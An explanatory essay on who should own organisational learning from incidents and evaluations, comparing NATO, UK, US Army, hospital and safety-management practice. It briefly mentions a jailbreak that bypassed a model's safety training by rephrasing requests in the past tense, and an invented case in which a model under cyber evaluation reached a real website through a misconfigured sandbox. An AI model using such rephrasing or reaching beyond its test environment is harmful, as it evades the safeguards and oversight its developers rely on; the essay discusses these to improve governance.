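# Who should own organisational learning from incidents and evaluations

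## What it means to own an organisation's learning

Organisational learning is the process by which an organisation changes how it works in response to experience. Armed forces, hospitals, airlines and, more recently, companies that build artificial intelligence all have a formal process in which staff report a problem, analysts look for the cause, and somebody recommends a change. A common complaint is that the reports pile up while the work goes on as before. Owning the learning means having to answer for it when that happens.

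Organisations learn from incidents and evaluations. An incident is an event that caused harm or could have, including a near miss. An evaluation is a planned test or review of a system, unit or exercise, and it can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. The owner is the person or body answerable for turning findings from either source into changes in practice.

### From a finding to a changed practice

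NATO's *Lessons Learned Handbook* (2022) borrows a three-stage scheme from the writer Nick Milton: identification, action and institutionalisation. First, people review what happened and work out why. Next, someone changes how things are done. Then the organisation makes the change permanent, for instance by writing it into doctrine and procedures, so that people not involved in the original event also work in the new way.

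The UK government's *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance*, written for emergency planners, illustrates all three with one example. During an exercise, observers repeatedly note that information for the public goes out late. Analysts complete the identification by tracing the delay to clearance procedures that few people understood and that didn't allow for key staff being absent. Within six weeks, officials rewrite the procedures and rehearse them in a small table-top exercise. The training team then adds the new version to the annual exercises, where staff will meet it again.

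At the end of the first stage the organisation has a lesson identified, which is an analysed finding with a recommendation that has not yet changed practice. A lesson is learned only when the finding has changed how the organisation works and someone has checked the change. Emergency managers in Australia make the same distinction, and the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience (AIDR) warns them that identifying a lesson does not automatically mean anyone will learn it. NATO similarly states that "A lesson is not learned until something changes in the way we operate." The everyday phrase "lessons learned" obscures this distinction. Chuka and Neill (2011), in *A Research and Analysis Framework for a Strategic-Level Lessons Learned Process*, written for the Canadian military, dislike the phrase because it presumes that a solution follows as soon as someone spots the problem, and that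 the whole organisation then absorbs it.

There is less agreement on how much proof a lesson learned requires. NATO asks for validation "when necessary". The UK government wants a successful evaluation before anyone calls a lesson "implemented", and has a further grade, "embedded", for changes that last. The stricter usage suits a question about ownership better, because if the people who make a change may also decide that it needs no check, a lesson can count as learned on their word alone.

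### Local and strategic-level learning

Many lessons concern only the team that found them. A workshop that keeps mislaying a tool can hang it on a hook without asking permission. The UK government favours making decisions at the lowest appropriate level and coordinating at the highest necessary level.

A patch falls short of local learning. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures, most of them mundane, such as missing supplies or information. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but nothing was done to stop the linen running out again. Nurses dealt with 93% of the problems this way, getting what they needed and doing nothing further. Only 7% of their responses drew attention to the cause, even though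 the researchers counted any attempt to raise the matter. They had picked eight of the hospitals for excellent nursing, and the ninth was in the middle of a programme of organisational change, so ordinary hospitals may well do worse.

Nurses often could not fix the causes themselves. About 91% of the problems came from a breakdown in getting information or materials to the nurse, and five of the twelve nurses Tucker and Edmondson interviewed said that many problems began in other departments. For example, a ward that can change how it stores linen still has no control over the laundry's delivery schedule.

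A lesson does not become strategic just by crossing a boundary. Another nurse in the study needed only one telephone call to the manager of an intensive care unit, who could then talk to a new recruit who had left a specialised bed on the wrong ward. Strategic-level learning requires changes to policy, budgets, structure or priorities across departments, which a telephone call rarely achieves. *The Local and Variegated Nature of Learning in Organizations* (Edmondson, 2002), a study of twelve teams ranging from strategic planners to factory workers, separates reflection, which yields insight, from action, which produces change, and argues that learning in organisations is local. According to the summary of Edmondson's work in the SERP Institute's *What do we mean by organizational learning?*, a team may learn with energy and excitement and still be unable to convince anyone else to work differently.

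Chuka and Neill were advising a defence department that, in 2011, had no process for strategic-level lessons. They did not think it could just extend its tactical process to the strategic level. It would have to define the limits of that level, work out which questions to ask, and find a leader to own the learning. Finding a leader worried them because the people responsible for a policy tend to protect it. They therefore proposed a change authority, someone with enough rank to order the change and override objections to it. They argued from military history and organisation theory, writing for one client, and did not compare organisations with and without such a person. Their argument does fit what practitioners report. Asked why the Canadian forces had struggled with strategic lessons when their tactical process worked well, an interviewee told Canadian Government Executive that people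 close to "the sound of the guns" have to adapt, while those further away understand less.

### Evaluations and incidents as sources

Before an evaluation begins, somebody has decided what to test and under what conditions, and usually who will read the results. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, the American scheme for emergency exercises, lets communities assess their capabilities and deal with weak points. In Kentucky Emergency Management's outline of the process, it is clear before the exercise who will receive the findings. Elected and appointed officials review the draft report, confirm the observations and decide which of them need action. The organisations involved then make the corrections and keep the officials informed.

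Incidents turn up in whichever department they hit, and the monitoring system may miss them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. But an incident can expose a failure that no tester thought of, because tests cover anticipated failures under controlled conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the difference between test results and real-world behaviour an "evaluation gap". In one of its examples, researchers got past a model's safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

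Managers can also dismiss findings from evaluations more easily than findings from incidents. Chuka and Neill insist that an organisation cannot learn from events that never happened. They were criticising speculation about imagined futures, but a manager with a deadline can use the same argument against an evaluation, because the failure occurred in an artificial setting and hurt nobody. Managers can dismiss near misses in the same way, and some official definitions exclude them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already occurred, whereas California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, also covers certain cases in which a model's deception only raises the risk of catastrophe.

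*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues for taking near misses seriously as evidence about a system's health, and for set routines that use field observations to revise tests, policies and operator guidance. If incidents are to change the tests, there is some reason to give both the same owner.

### Five tasks and seven candidates

Owning an organisation's learning involves five tasks: finding problems, deciding what to change, providing people and money, making the change, and checking that it works and lasts. Different people usually do these tasks, and NATO assigns several of them to separate bodies.

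Finding problems is the most widely shared task, since the staff who do the work are often the only people who know that something is wrong with it. Deciding whether to act on them takes authority as well as judgement, because an organisation may have good reasons to leave a problem alone. At NATO, the deciding body can "note" a lesson identified instead of approving it, and a noted lesson goes into the archive.

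The third task is easy to overlook because a list of fixes looks like progress. *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill*, an article for software engineers, describes what usually happens after an outage. A group meets for an hour to brainstorm fixes, and someone may enter them in a tracking system. Then a promised feature or a big migration takes up everyone's time. No one refuses to do the fixes, but no one sets aside time for them. In the industry survey behind the article, 91% of respondents saw collecting and recording fixes as the core purpose of the meeting. NATO addresses this problem by making leaders commit the resources when they approve the action.

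The people whose work has to change are responsible for making the change, whoever found the fault. The same article describes a customer-support team that handled many security issues but could not contact the security engineers, who worked in another state, and an incident followed. The remedy was a permanent channel between the two groups, with training that the company eventually extended to a series of teams.

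Checking comes last, when the project already looks finished. The UK government warns that people drift back to old habits unless someone keeps testing the new ones. The most convincing test is a check by people who did not make the change.

For complicated recommendations, the UK government suggests dividing the work into "chunks", each with its own owner. That is a sensible way to organise the fourth task, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the whole. The owner of the whole need not perform all five tasks, but has to know when one stalls and do something about it.

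Seven roles have a plausible claim:

- The chief executive, or a deputy with the same authority, can settle disputes between departments and move money among them.
- A line manager belongs to line management, the chain of managers or commanders who direct the organisation's main work, and so controls the people who have to change what they do.
- Lessons staff are specialists who collect, analyse, track and share lessons but usually cannot order changes.
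- A safety function is a unit responsible for safety that stands apart from line management and its deadlines.
- Internal audit examines governance, risk management and controls and, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain, reports directly to the board to protect its independence.
- A board committee is a small group of directors who question executives on the full board's behalf.
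- An outside investigator has no stake in the organisation's own account of events, which is why Chuka and Neill want outsiders to do the analysis.

### An invented example

In this fictional example, an AI developer (a company that trains and releases the most capable AI models) is six days from releasing a new model. A six-person team is testing how well the model can break into computer networks. The team's test environment is a set of dummy servers, rented from a supplier, that should have no connection to the internet.

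A tester sees an unfamiliar address in an evaluation's logs. The supplier misconfigured the test environment and left a connection open, and the model sent two requests to a real website. The requests did no damage, but the evaluation has still produced an incident, because a near miss counts as one.

By Thursday the team has stopped the run and got the supplier to close the connection. It has also written a short script that tries to reach the internet before every test and halts the test if it connects. A colleague from elsewhere in the company opens a connection on purpose, and the script detects it. By the team's own routine, the lesson has been learned, though someone should check again in a few months.

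Then one of the six asks why the connection was open. The supplier resets its configuration with each software update, and the contract does not oblige it to tell customers. Two other teams use the same supplier. The tester who noticed the address learned to read such logs in a previous job, as the company's own course does not teach it. The team now doubts some of its earlier results, and repeating them would take nine days.

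| Remedy | Can the test team do it? | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Close the connection | Yes, with the supplier's help | Team leader |
| Check for internet access before each of its own tests | Yes | Team leader |
| Introduce the same check in the other two teams | No, it can only recommend it | The manager above all three teams |
| Make the supplier announce changes and prove that the environment is sealed | No | Whoever controls contracts |
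| Teach every tester to read the logs | No | Whoever controls training and testers' time |
| Delay the release until the team has repeated the doubtful tests | No | Whoever sets release dates |

The last three remedies belong to three different departments, and each department can act reasonably while the problem remains unsolved. The purchasing department accepts the finding and plans to raise it when the contract comes up for renewal in fourteen months. The training department has room for new material in next year's course. The release manager has read that the connection is closed, which is true, and sees no reason to move the date. The entry on the company's register reads "lesson identified, actions in progress". One executive could reopen the contract now, pay for the training and delay the release until the tests are repeated, but she has seen only a line in a weekly summary.

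## Theory: arguments about where ownership should sit

The executive in that example had enough power to make all three departments act, which is one reason to let whoever has the most power own the learning. Organisation theorists caution that the people with power over a practice have often built it, and that people tend to defend what they have built.

### Why people defend the routines they run

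*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of earlier research, describes learning as converting past experience into routines. Routines include rules, procedures and technologies, along with the beliefs that support them, and they continue to guide work after the people who lived through the original events have left. But someone has to run each routine, and running it becomes part of that person's job. Levitt and March write that organisations create "advocates for routines" in this way.

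A team can keep using an inferior procedure without anyone acting in bad faith. The team gets good at it through daily use, and a better procedure then looks worse on first trial because nobody has practised it. Levitt and March call this a competency trap and give the standard typewriter keyboard as an example. The trap complicates the idea that the people who know the work best should decide how to change it, since much of what they know is how to do it the current way.

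A stake in a policy also affects how people explain its failures. According to Levitt and March, leaders tend to credit themselves for successes and blame failures on other people or outside forces, while their opponents do the reverse. Supporters of a policy tend to conclude that people didn't pursue it hard enough. An owner who supports the policy can draw a lesson from any incident, but that lesson may well be a call for more training or stricter compliance. A replacement wouldn't be neutral either, because new leaders tend to judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did. Serious accidents are especially hard to learn from because they are rare and arguments over liability get mixed up with arguments over cause.

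The remark about advocates in Levitt and March's review is plausible, and Chuka and Neill rely on it. But the remark is two sentences long and cites one earlier work, which is weak support for a rule about ownership. Levitt and March also do not estimate how often such advocates block good changes or bad ones.

### Correcting an action or questioning its purpose

*What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, by Argyris and Schön, distinguishes two kinds of learning. In single-loop learning, people change their actions, or the assumptions behind them, but keep the same values and standards. In double-loop learning, they change the values and standards too. Argyris and Schön illustrate the difference with a comparison borrowed from the cybernetics writer W. Ross Ashby. A thermostat that switches the heating on when a room gets cold is like single-loop learning, and asking whether the thermostat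 is at the right setting is like double-loop learning.

The testing team's script, which halts a test if the test can reach the internet, is an example of single-loop learning. The company faces a double-loop question when it decides whether to keep to a release date despite doubts about some of its test results, because it has to rank releasing on time against being sure of the results. The team can raise that question, but it has no power over how the company ranks the two.

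Argyris and Schön's main example is a chemical company that set up a research division to grow. Some of the division's inventions suited consumer products, but the company made intermediate materials and did not know consumer markets. The better the researchers did their job, the more they disrupted the predictable operations that managers also valued. Some managers sided with growth and others with predictability.

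If the chief executive backs the researchers and wins because he outranks everyone else, Argyris and Schön do not count that as learning. They also exclude a compromise that only reflects a stalemate, because in either case neither side is likely to understand the conflict any better afterwards. They would count an inquiry in which the two camps worked out how much growth to give up for a given gain in predictability, or asked why they held those standards.

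One weakness in the case for a powerful owner is that rank can start a change more easily than it can make the change last. An imposed change can still count as a lesson learned, but the managers who lost the argument have not changed their minds, and they may let the new practice lapse once the chief executive's attention moves elsewhere.

### Chuka and Neill's division of the work

Chuka and Neill propose solving the problem of advocates by giving analysis and authority to different people. They want a disinterested outside agency to do the analysis, because an organisation's members settle on an agreed version of its history and may not notice the limits of that version. Outsiders also find it easier to ask why something happened without assigning blame.

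An organisation may refuse to address a fault, however good the analysis of it is. NATO makes decisions by consensus, although no formal agreement requires it to. Analyses of its Operation Allied Force identified profound weaknesses in this practice, yet the alliance's governing council never formally considered changing it, according to a council official whom Neill interviewed in 2004. No higher authority could make the council consider a change. A government department, by contrast, has ministers above it, and Chuka and Neill conclude that some changes have to come from above.

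Chuka and Neill's change authority owns the learning process from start to finish. That person protects the independence of the analysis, makes sure staff hand over their data, applies the lessons across the whole organisation and has the changes tested in trials and in later operations. Chuka and Neill describe this as leadership rather than management, because management keeps routines going and this task is to disrupt them without stopping the organisation's work.

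Chuka and Neill found no single person in Canadian defence who qualified. The deputy minister, a civilian, has the central role in advising on policy. The chief of the defence staff is the senior officer and the only person the National Defence Act authorises to issue commands to the forces. Only the two together have the necessary reach. Chuka and Neill considered assigning the department's internal lessons to the officer and external ones to the civilian, but rejected this as impractical because neither kind is purely military or purely political. Where a lesson affects other government departments or the cabinet, they make the minister the change authority.

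The obvious flaw in a shared post is that it divides command, and Chuka and Neill admit that most historical sources argue against this. They accept the pair as unavoidable given how Canada organises its defence. Desmond Morton, whom they quote, warned that if the two do not work well together they "become enemies with a paralysing sting". Chuka and Neill leave the pair to divide the tasks between themselves, so there could still be lessons that neither of these very senior people takes on.

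They also expect strategic learning to be slow. The German army drew tactical lessons from the Somme during the battle and taught them to soldiers on their way to the front, but strategic analysts need cabinet papers, after-action reports and frank interviews, few of which are available until the fighting has ended. Work in hospitals and software companies does not stop, so an owner there has to act on findings before anyone can write the full history.

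Chuka and Neill warn against careless comparisons between militaries and companies. Armed forces exist to use force on behalf of the state, which gives them structures and ethical demands that other organisations largely lack. Treating a military like any other large organisation can therefore produce the wrong lessons. Chuka and Neill allow limited comparisons with adequate caveats, and their own paper needs such caveats because most organisation theory comes from civilian bureaucracies and business.

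Their diagnosis probably applies to companies better than their remedy does. Managers anywhere may protect their own policies, but a chief executive cannot command employees as a general commands soldiers, and answers to a board instead of a minister.

### Hopkins's case for a strong centre

Someone with the rank to order a change still has to hear about the problem. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial accidents, therefore concentrates on reporting lines in *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change* (2025). Boeing had two 737 Max crashes, which he attributes to poor engineering design, and a later accident in which part of a fuselage blew away. Its chief executive responded by commissioning new company values and telling employees that changing the culture "starts with each of us".

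Hopkins thinks this puts the responsibility in the wrong place. He argues that urging people to change their values seldom works. Executives can, however, change what the company measures, what it rewards and whom its quality inspectors report to, and he says attitudes will then follow.

Hopkins's best illustration is how train companies made punctuality matter, which he describes in *The use and abuse of culture* (2018), a talk to a safety seminar. Trains had to arrive within three minutes of schedule. Supervisors questioned late drivers, who in extreme cases faced a fine or a day's suspension, and top managers received the punctuality figures twice a day. The system worked so well that it became dangerous. The inquiry into a crash at Glenbrook, in New South Wales, named the culture of punctuality as one of the causes, because the driver was speeding to make up time. Hopkins argues that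 a company can build the same kind of system for safety.

He proposes a corporate safety centre for Boeing with real authority, whose head reports directly to the chief executive. An employee's written concern would go automatically to the immediate supervisor, a more senior manager in the same chain of command and the centre. The supervisor would have to reply, and all three recipients would see the answer. The centre would assess the risk in every report and make sure line managers dealt with the most significant ones. If a remedy would cost millions of dollars, the head of the centre would put the case to the chief executive.

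The last step connects finding a problem with paying to fix it. Hopkins says that a few months before a major accident at Texas City, BP trained workers there to report warning signs but provided no extra resources for responding, and the workers quickly became disillusioned.

Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, draw on three situations at a decentralised oil and gas company to argue for more centralisation and greater independence from business pressure. Hopkins (2019), in *Organising for Safety*, likewise argues that decentralised structures allow profit and production to take precedence over safety. In healthcare, *Culture follows structure*, by England's health services safety investigator, HSSIB, attributes staff silence to the system people work in and recommends "named accountabilities at the most senior level".

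Hopkins wrote or co-wrote most of this work, so it does not amount to several independent findings. Three bad outcomes at one decentralised company also cannot show how often centralised companies fail.

A safety centre that reports to the chief executive is independent of the factory manager, but it is also still exposed to pressures on the chief executive. Hopkins partly acknowledges this difficulty. He says that structures reflect leaders' priorities, which may in turn depend on regulators, markets and public opinion. Railway managers were so strict about punctuality because politicians and the public put pressure on them.

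### The case for the people who do the work

Hopkins told the trade publication *Safety Solutions* that safety "is not about changes at a grassroots level" and that companies need a chief risk officer with the power to set how people work. Lees (2024), in *Safety Leadership*, argues instead for the ordinary chain of command, because people respond mainly to whoever controls the consequences of their behaviour, usually their boss, and extra reporting lines leave them unsure whom to satisfy.

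One of Hopkins's own stories fits this view rather well. Shell was about to have a large vessel built in a Korean shipyard and considered the yards' death rate unacceptable, so it wrote into the contract that if anyone died, the senior manager of that area would lose the job immediately. After the first death the manager was dismissed, and by Hopkins's account behaviour in the yard changed at once. He gives no figures, and the threat of dismissal also gives managers a motive to conceal problems. Still, Shell got its result by making a line manager answerable, and the story mentions no central safety office.

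The people who do the work also know things that head office does not. The nurse who ran out of clean linen knew when it ran out and what she had to do to get more. Without such knowledge, a central office may write rules that nobody can follow, and Hopkins lists unworkable procedures among the reasons workers ignore rules.

Another argument is that if a safety department receives every report, a supervisor can forward a problem and feel that it is now someone else's duty. The department cannot change the supervisor's work, so the problem remains, and nobody close to it feels responsible. The three lines model, a common way of dividing up risk management, is meant to prevent this by leaving risks with the managers whose work creates them.

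As a safeguard, Hopkins's proposal for Boeing requires supervisors to answer every report and the centre to monitor their responses. His disagreement with advocates of line ownership is therefore narrower than his rhetoric suggests. Like them, he expects line managers to fix most problems, but he wants someone outside their chain of command to notice when they don't.

Central units can also hinder learning. Safety staff have their own routines, and may come to defend their forms and databases as stubbornly as production managers defend their schedules. Chuka and Neill cite the strategist Edward Luttwak, who thought permanent reorganisation at the Pentagon produced chaos. Levitt and March argue that when an organisation changes often, people have no time to understand the effect of one change before the next, so the changes are more likely to produce random drift than improvement.

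Line ownership works best when one manager controls everything the remedy requires. In the example, only an executive would have authority over all the departments, and that executive would no longer do the work and would have lost the advantage of knowing it closely.

### Authority against independence

The person who can order a change may also have caused the problem. This is more likely the more senior the owner is, because senior people set the policies and budgets that strategic-level learning has to change. Suppose the executive in the example had chosen the supplier herself because it was cheap. She would still be best placed to reopen the contract, but would also have the strongest reason to see the open connection as a testing team's mistake.

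An outside investigator has no such reason, but cannot reopen the contract. Moving ownership up another level, from the executive to the board or from officials to the minister, may give it to someone with less to defend. But the new owner will also know less about the work, and may have approved the same budget.

Chuka and Neill's division between outside analyst and change authority deals with part of this, because the analyst's account of events does not depend on the executive's wish to look good. But in their scheme the change authority is also supposed to guarantee that the analysis is independent and addresses the right questions, even when the evidence points to the change authority itself. Hopkins's safety centre has a similar weakness, because its head needs the chief executive's support to get funding and keep the job.

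It would help if the analysts could take a finding to someone above the owner, and if people who did not make the change did the final check. The owner would keep the authority to decide and to spend, but would lose control over what counts as a problem or a fix. This takes more time, and it can produce the confusion of multiple reporting lines that Lees complains about.

### Where lessons get lost: a calculation

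An invented calculation helps to show what is at stake in choosing an owner. Imagine 100 problems that deserve a remedy. Staff find 80% of them. Managers decide to act on 50% of those found, departments carry out 60% of the actions decided on, and 70% of the completed changes last. Multiplying the four shares gives the number of lasting changes:

100 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 16.8, or about 17.

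Of the five tasks of ownership, providing money and people affects the share that departments carry out, and checking affects the share that lasts. The table shows what happens when these shares change.

| Case | Found | Decided on | Carried out | Lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 40 | 24 | 17 |
| Detection rises to 95% | 95 | 47.5 | 28.5 | 20 |
| Decisions rise to 90% | 80 | 72 | 43.2 | 30 |
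| Decisions rise to 90%, but departments carry out only 40% | 80 | 72 | 28.8 | 20 |

Better detection adds about three lasting changes, while deciding to act more often adds more than thirteen. The comparison is a little unfair, since detection rises by 15 percentage points and decisions by 40. If decisions also rose by 15 points, to 65%, about 22 changes would last, only slightly more than the 20 with better detection.

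Even perfect detection would raise the total to only 21, because half of the findings would still not be acted on. An organisation with these rates could spend heavily on lessons staff and reporting systems and gain little, unless it also had someone with the authority to act on the findings.

The last row of the table shows the risk of relying on authority alone. If a forceful executive gets 90% of findings approved, but resentful or overstretched departments then carry out only 40% of the actions, most of the gain disappears. If they carry out only a third, all of the gain disappears.

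The calculation also rests on assumptions that real organisations may violate:

- All problems count equally. In practice, one remedy that prevents a disaster may be worth more than the other 99 together.
- Every problem on the list deserves action. Real findings include some that managers are right to leave alone, so a high rate of approval is not always a good sign.
- A change at one stage leaves the others as they were. If managers have time to approve only 40 actions, finding 95 problems instead of 80 achieves nothing. If workers see that nobody acts on their reports, as Hopkins says happened at BP, they may stop reporting and detection will fall.

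Different percentages could also reverse the conclusion. If staff found only 20% of problems and managers acted on 90% of those, the organisation would gain more from improving detection, and the people closest to the work would have a stronger claim to own the learning.

Theory cannot supply these percentages. Levitt and March give a reason to expect that some recommendations will be lost when managers decide on them, because managers defend their routines, while Argyris and Schön give a reason to expect losses later, after someone has imposed a change on people who never accepted it. Both could be right about the same organisation, and finding out which loss is larger requires tracking each recommendation from the first report to the final check.

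## Military rules: who decides, who acts and who checks

Several armed forces have directives and handbooks that set out who handles a finding at each stage, from the first report to the final check. These documents show who is supposed to have the power to act on a finding and who can stop it, but not whether anyone uses that power. A busy commander can follow the rules only on paper, or quietly neglect them.

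### NATO's division of roles

The *Lessons Learned Handbook* mainly describes how the NATO Command Structure works. This is the alliance's permanent military organisation, in which one strategic command runs operations and another develops forces and doctrine. Member countries can use the same scheme as a guide for their own forces.

NATO gives leaders, lessons staff and everyone else a different job at each of three stages of learning. Leaders decide what to look for, approve remedies and assign the work, and endorse the outcome. Lessons staff collect and analyse observations, track the remedies and share the results. Everyone else contributes expertise, carries out the remedies and reuses what colleagues elsewhere have learned.

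Under this scheme, lessons staff neither order changes nor make them. Yet the handbook complains that many people in NATO seem to think having lessons staff frees them from any duty to learn. It gives no figures for how common this attitude is.

Each headquarters has a lessons officer, and each of its divisions has a point of contact who does the job on top of other duties. NATO wants the lessons officer to have a direct line to the chief of staff, the senior officer who runs the headquarters for the commander. If the chief of staff is uninterested, the lessons officer can do little except keep the records up to date. The handbook lists too few staff, too little money and roundabout procedures among the usual reasons why remedies stall, and says that engaged leaders greatly reduce these risks.

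### One observation through the NATO process

The handbook contains a sample observation adapted from a real one. A team leader at an air headquarters briefs a working group on current cyber threats. Someone notices that the headquarters has no tool or procedure for keeping a shared picture of those threats, so one unit may know about a threat that another does not. The suggested remedy is a common procedure and tool for NATO and its member countries, which an air headquarters could not introduce alone.

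Any member of staff can write such an observation and enter it in the NATO Lessons Learned Portal, the alliance's lessons database. The commander may have set priorities and deadlines beforehand, but staff can report other matters too. A local portal manager, usually the lessons officer, then accepts or rejects the entry. The manager checks whether it is based on facts, whether the fault lies in the system rather than in one person's mistake, and whether the portal already holds a solution. A rejected observation goes into an archive, and only the portal's central managers can take it out.

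Lessons staff, with help from specialists, analyse the accepted observation to find the root cause and a remedy. They must then name a single "tasking authority", the body with the power to order that remedy. If the analysts of the cyber problem name the air headquarters, they will probably get only a local fix, because that headquarters cannot tell the rest of NATO which tool to use. The recommendation in NATO's own sample names no tasking authority, although the portal has a separate field for one.

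The leaders of the headquarters where the observation arose then decide whether to endorse it. An endorsed observation becomes a "lesson identified". In NATO's vocabulary, endorsement means only that the leaders agree with the finding, and someone else may still have to approve it. The leaders send the lesson up or across the chain of command to the tasking authority.

The tasking authority can approve the lesson, note it or ask for more analysis. If it notes the cyber lesson, it must tell the air headquarters why. If it approves the lesson, it commits the resources and picks one or more "action bodies" to do the work. Each action body drafts a plan that sets milestones and describes how to test the result, gets the tasking authority's agreement and reports on progress.

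Validation comes next, and NATO's publications differ on who does it. The handbook makes the tasking authority responsible for validation and lets it decide how much proof is needed, with more for remedies that have wide effects or affect vital missions. An expert from outside the action body could evaluate the result "when time allows". *Lessons Learned*, a web page by NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC), instead has the action body validate its own work and report to the tasking authority. In both, the tasking authority then changes the portal entry to "lesson learned".

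The handbook also reprints the governing directive's glossary, which sets an even looser standard. Under it, a lesson is learned once its remedy has been approved and implemented. The cyber lesson would therefore count as learned on the day the new tool goes live, even if nobody opens it.

Finally, the headquarters shares the lesson through the portal, newsletters and training courses. NATO wants sharing to begin much earlier, provided people label unproven findings as unproven. It also allows a shorter process in emergencies, when a commander may have several action bodies try different remedies at once and keep the best. Once the emergency has passed, the problem is supposed to go back through the full process.

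The Joint Warfare Centre, which runs large NATO exercises, has written an account of how it applies all this. One officer and one civilian analyst reduce as many as 200 observations from an exercise to 30 or 40 lessons. The rank of the decision-maker rises with the number of departments involved:

- A lesson inside the exercise organisation goes to the officer who heads it.
- A lesson that crosses the centre's directorates goes to a board under the chief of staff.
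- A lesson that needs an outside authority goes into a report within 15 days of the end of the exercise, and the commander or deputy commander signs a letter to that authority.

The third route shows the limit of the centre's power, because its commander can order his own directorates to change but can only write to anyone outside them.

### NATO headquarters and the lessons centre

A junior officer in a military command can start a lessons process with an observation. At NATO headquarters, where officials deal with the alliance's policy, senior management has to start it. The deputy secretary general and the director general of the International Military Staff can tell the senior managers below them to carry one out.

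The rule ensures that any process that begins has a powerful sponsor. It also lets people who help make policy decide whether anyone examines the results, which is the conflict of interest that worried Chuka and Neill.

The Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC) in Lisbon is the closest thing NATO has to a central lessons office. It manages the portal, trains lessons officers and analyses problems that involve several organisations. According to an older JALLC page, it produces about eight analyses a year and is subordinate to the headquarters of the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation, who heads the strategic command that develops forces. It needs that headquarters' agreement even to help manage and spread lessons across NATO. More recently, the JALLC has described its mission as "monitoring and supervising" the lessons process, but the power to order a remedy stays with the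 tasking authority.

The centre cannot freely choose what to investigate either. According to the JALLC's *Analysis*, the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation assigns its work from requests by NATO bodies, giving priority to those endorsed by a senior leader, among others. An in-depth study takes six to nine months, and a rapid one takes weeks. The centre calls its perspective independent because it sits outside political and financial influences. That may protect a study's conclusions, but it does less to get a subject studied when no senior leader wants it to be. The centre sends each report to related stakeholders as well as to the body that requested it, and puts a copy on the classified portal, so the requesting body cannot easily suppress findings it dislikes.

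The centre also checks how well headquarters run their lessons work. In 2019 it was tasked with assessing thirteen of them, with repeat visits every two years. Lessons officers first rate their own headquarters, and a member of the centre's advisory team then goes through the answers with them. The assessment covers a headquarters' ability to make lessons permanent, but the officers who answer the questions also run the system being assessed.

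In November 2025 the centre published an assessment of its own reports from 2013 to 2024. JALLC (2025) concluded that the reports "unquestionably" benefit the alliance, citing a survey of NATO staff and references to the reports in other documents. The references show that people use the reports, but not that practice improved. The assessment also acknowledged that many staff did not know about the centre's analysis, that the governing directives were inconsistent, and that the centre, NATO's main analyst of lessons, had limited means of tracking the benefits of its own work.

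### The US Army's regulation

The U.S. Army regulation *AR 11-33 Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022) names the general or office responsible for each duty. It covers everything from small-unit tactics to strategy. The deputy chief of staff for operations, plans and training, a senior officer on the Army's central staff, sets the priorities through an annual plan.

The plan takes most of a year to prepare. Commands propose topics by the end of December. The Center for Army Lessons Learned turns them into a list for a general to approve in mid-February. The Center submits a recommended plan by 1 June, and the deputy chief of staff publishes the final version by 1 August. The Secretary of the Army or the chief of staff can order a special collection at any time.

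Problems that need a decision move up through three levels of the Army Lessons Learned Forum. A working group of staff officers considers them first, then a council of colonels under the Center's director, and finally a steering committee of generals, whose job is to resolve problems that affect the whole Army. The Center can therefore put a problem before people with the power to fix it, which a typical lessons office cannot do, but its director's own authority stops at the council of colonels.

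The regulation is less clear about which general owns the result. It makes the commander of Training and Doctrine Command the "senior lessons manager, senior responsible officer, and/or Army lead". The same commander co-chairs the steering committee with deputy commanders from three other large commands, but another paragraph makes the head of the Combined Arms Center its chair. That officer has "integration and coordination authority" across the Army, which is weaker than command. The deputy chief of staff monitors whether the recommended changes happen. If work on a lesson stalled, each of these officers could reasonably say that another was responsible.

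Under a 2018 directive, commanders of brigades and smaller units no longer have to take part in the lessons process. A brigade has several thousand soldiers, so the exemption covers most of the units where a problem would first appear. The deputy chief of staff can still order units to report on particular exercises or deployments, and the Center sent its own teams to collect observations at major events. The exemption spares commanders paperwork and gives headquarters more say over what is reported.

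The regulation includes a formal check on how units administer the programme. At least once every five years, an inspector appointed by the unit's own chief of staff or executive officer works through eight questions and reports to the unit's commander. The inspector asks, for instance, whether the unit has a trained lesson manager, a written policy and a way of reviewing observations, and whether larger units file their reports within 90 days. None of the questions is about whether the unit solved a problem it had recorded, so a unit could pass the inspection without having changed anything.

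NATO and the US Army use the word "validation" for different steps, which can mislead anyone comparing the two systems. In NATO, validation comes at the end and establishes whether a remedy worked. Under the US Army's regulation, a reviewer validates an observation near the start by deciding whether it is accurate and relevant, so a lesson can be "validated" before anyone has acted on it.

### The Army's reorganisation in 2025 and 2026

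Most of the organisations in that regulation have since merged or closed. The Army shut down Training and Doctrine Command in September 2025, and WYDaily's *End of an Era* (2025) reported that it would merge with Army Futures Command. The U.S. Army's *Transformation and Training Command activated* records that the combined organisation launched on 2 October. The Combined Arms Center became the U.S. Army Combined Arms Command under this new headquarters and described its mission and authorities as unchanged. In December, the Army folded Forces Command into a command for the Americas (Sampson, 2025, *Army stands up Western Hemisphere Command in major force restructure*). By then, three of the four commands that had shared the chair of the steering committee no longer existed separately.

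The Center for Army Lessons Learned outlasted its parent command by some months. In 2016 it belonged to the Mission Command Center of Excellence, which developed the Army's methods of command, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Lessons Learned Program* (2016). It was still publishing in February 2026, when its *CALL Insider newsletter, 1st QTR, FY26* (2026) included items on the forum and the wider programme. By mid-July the Army had closed both the Center and the Mission Command Center of Excellence.

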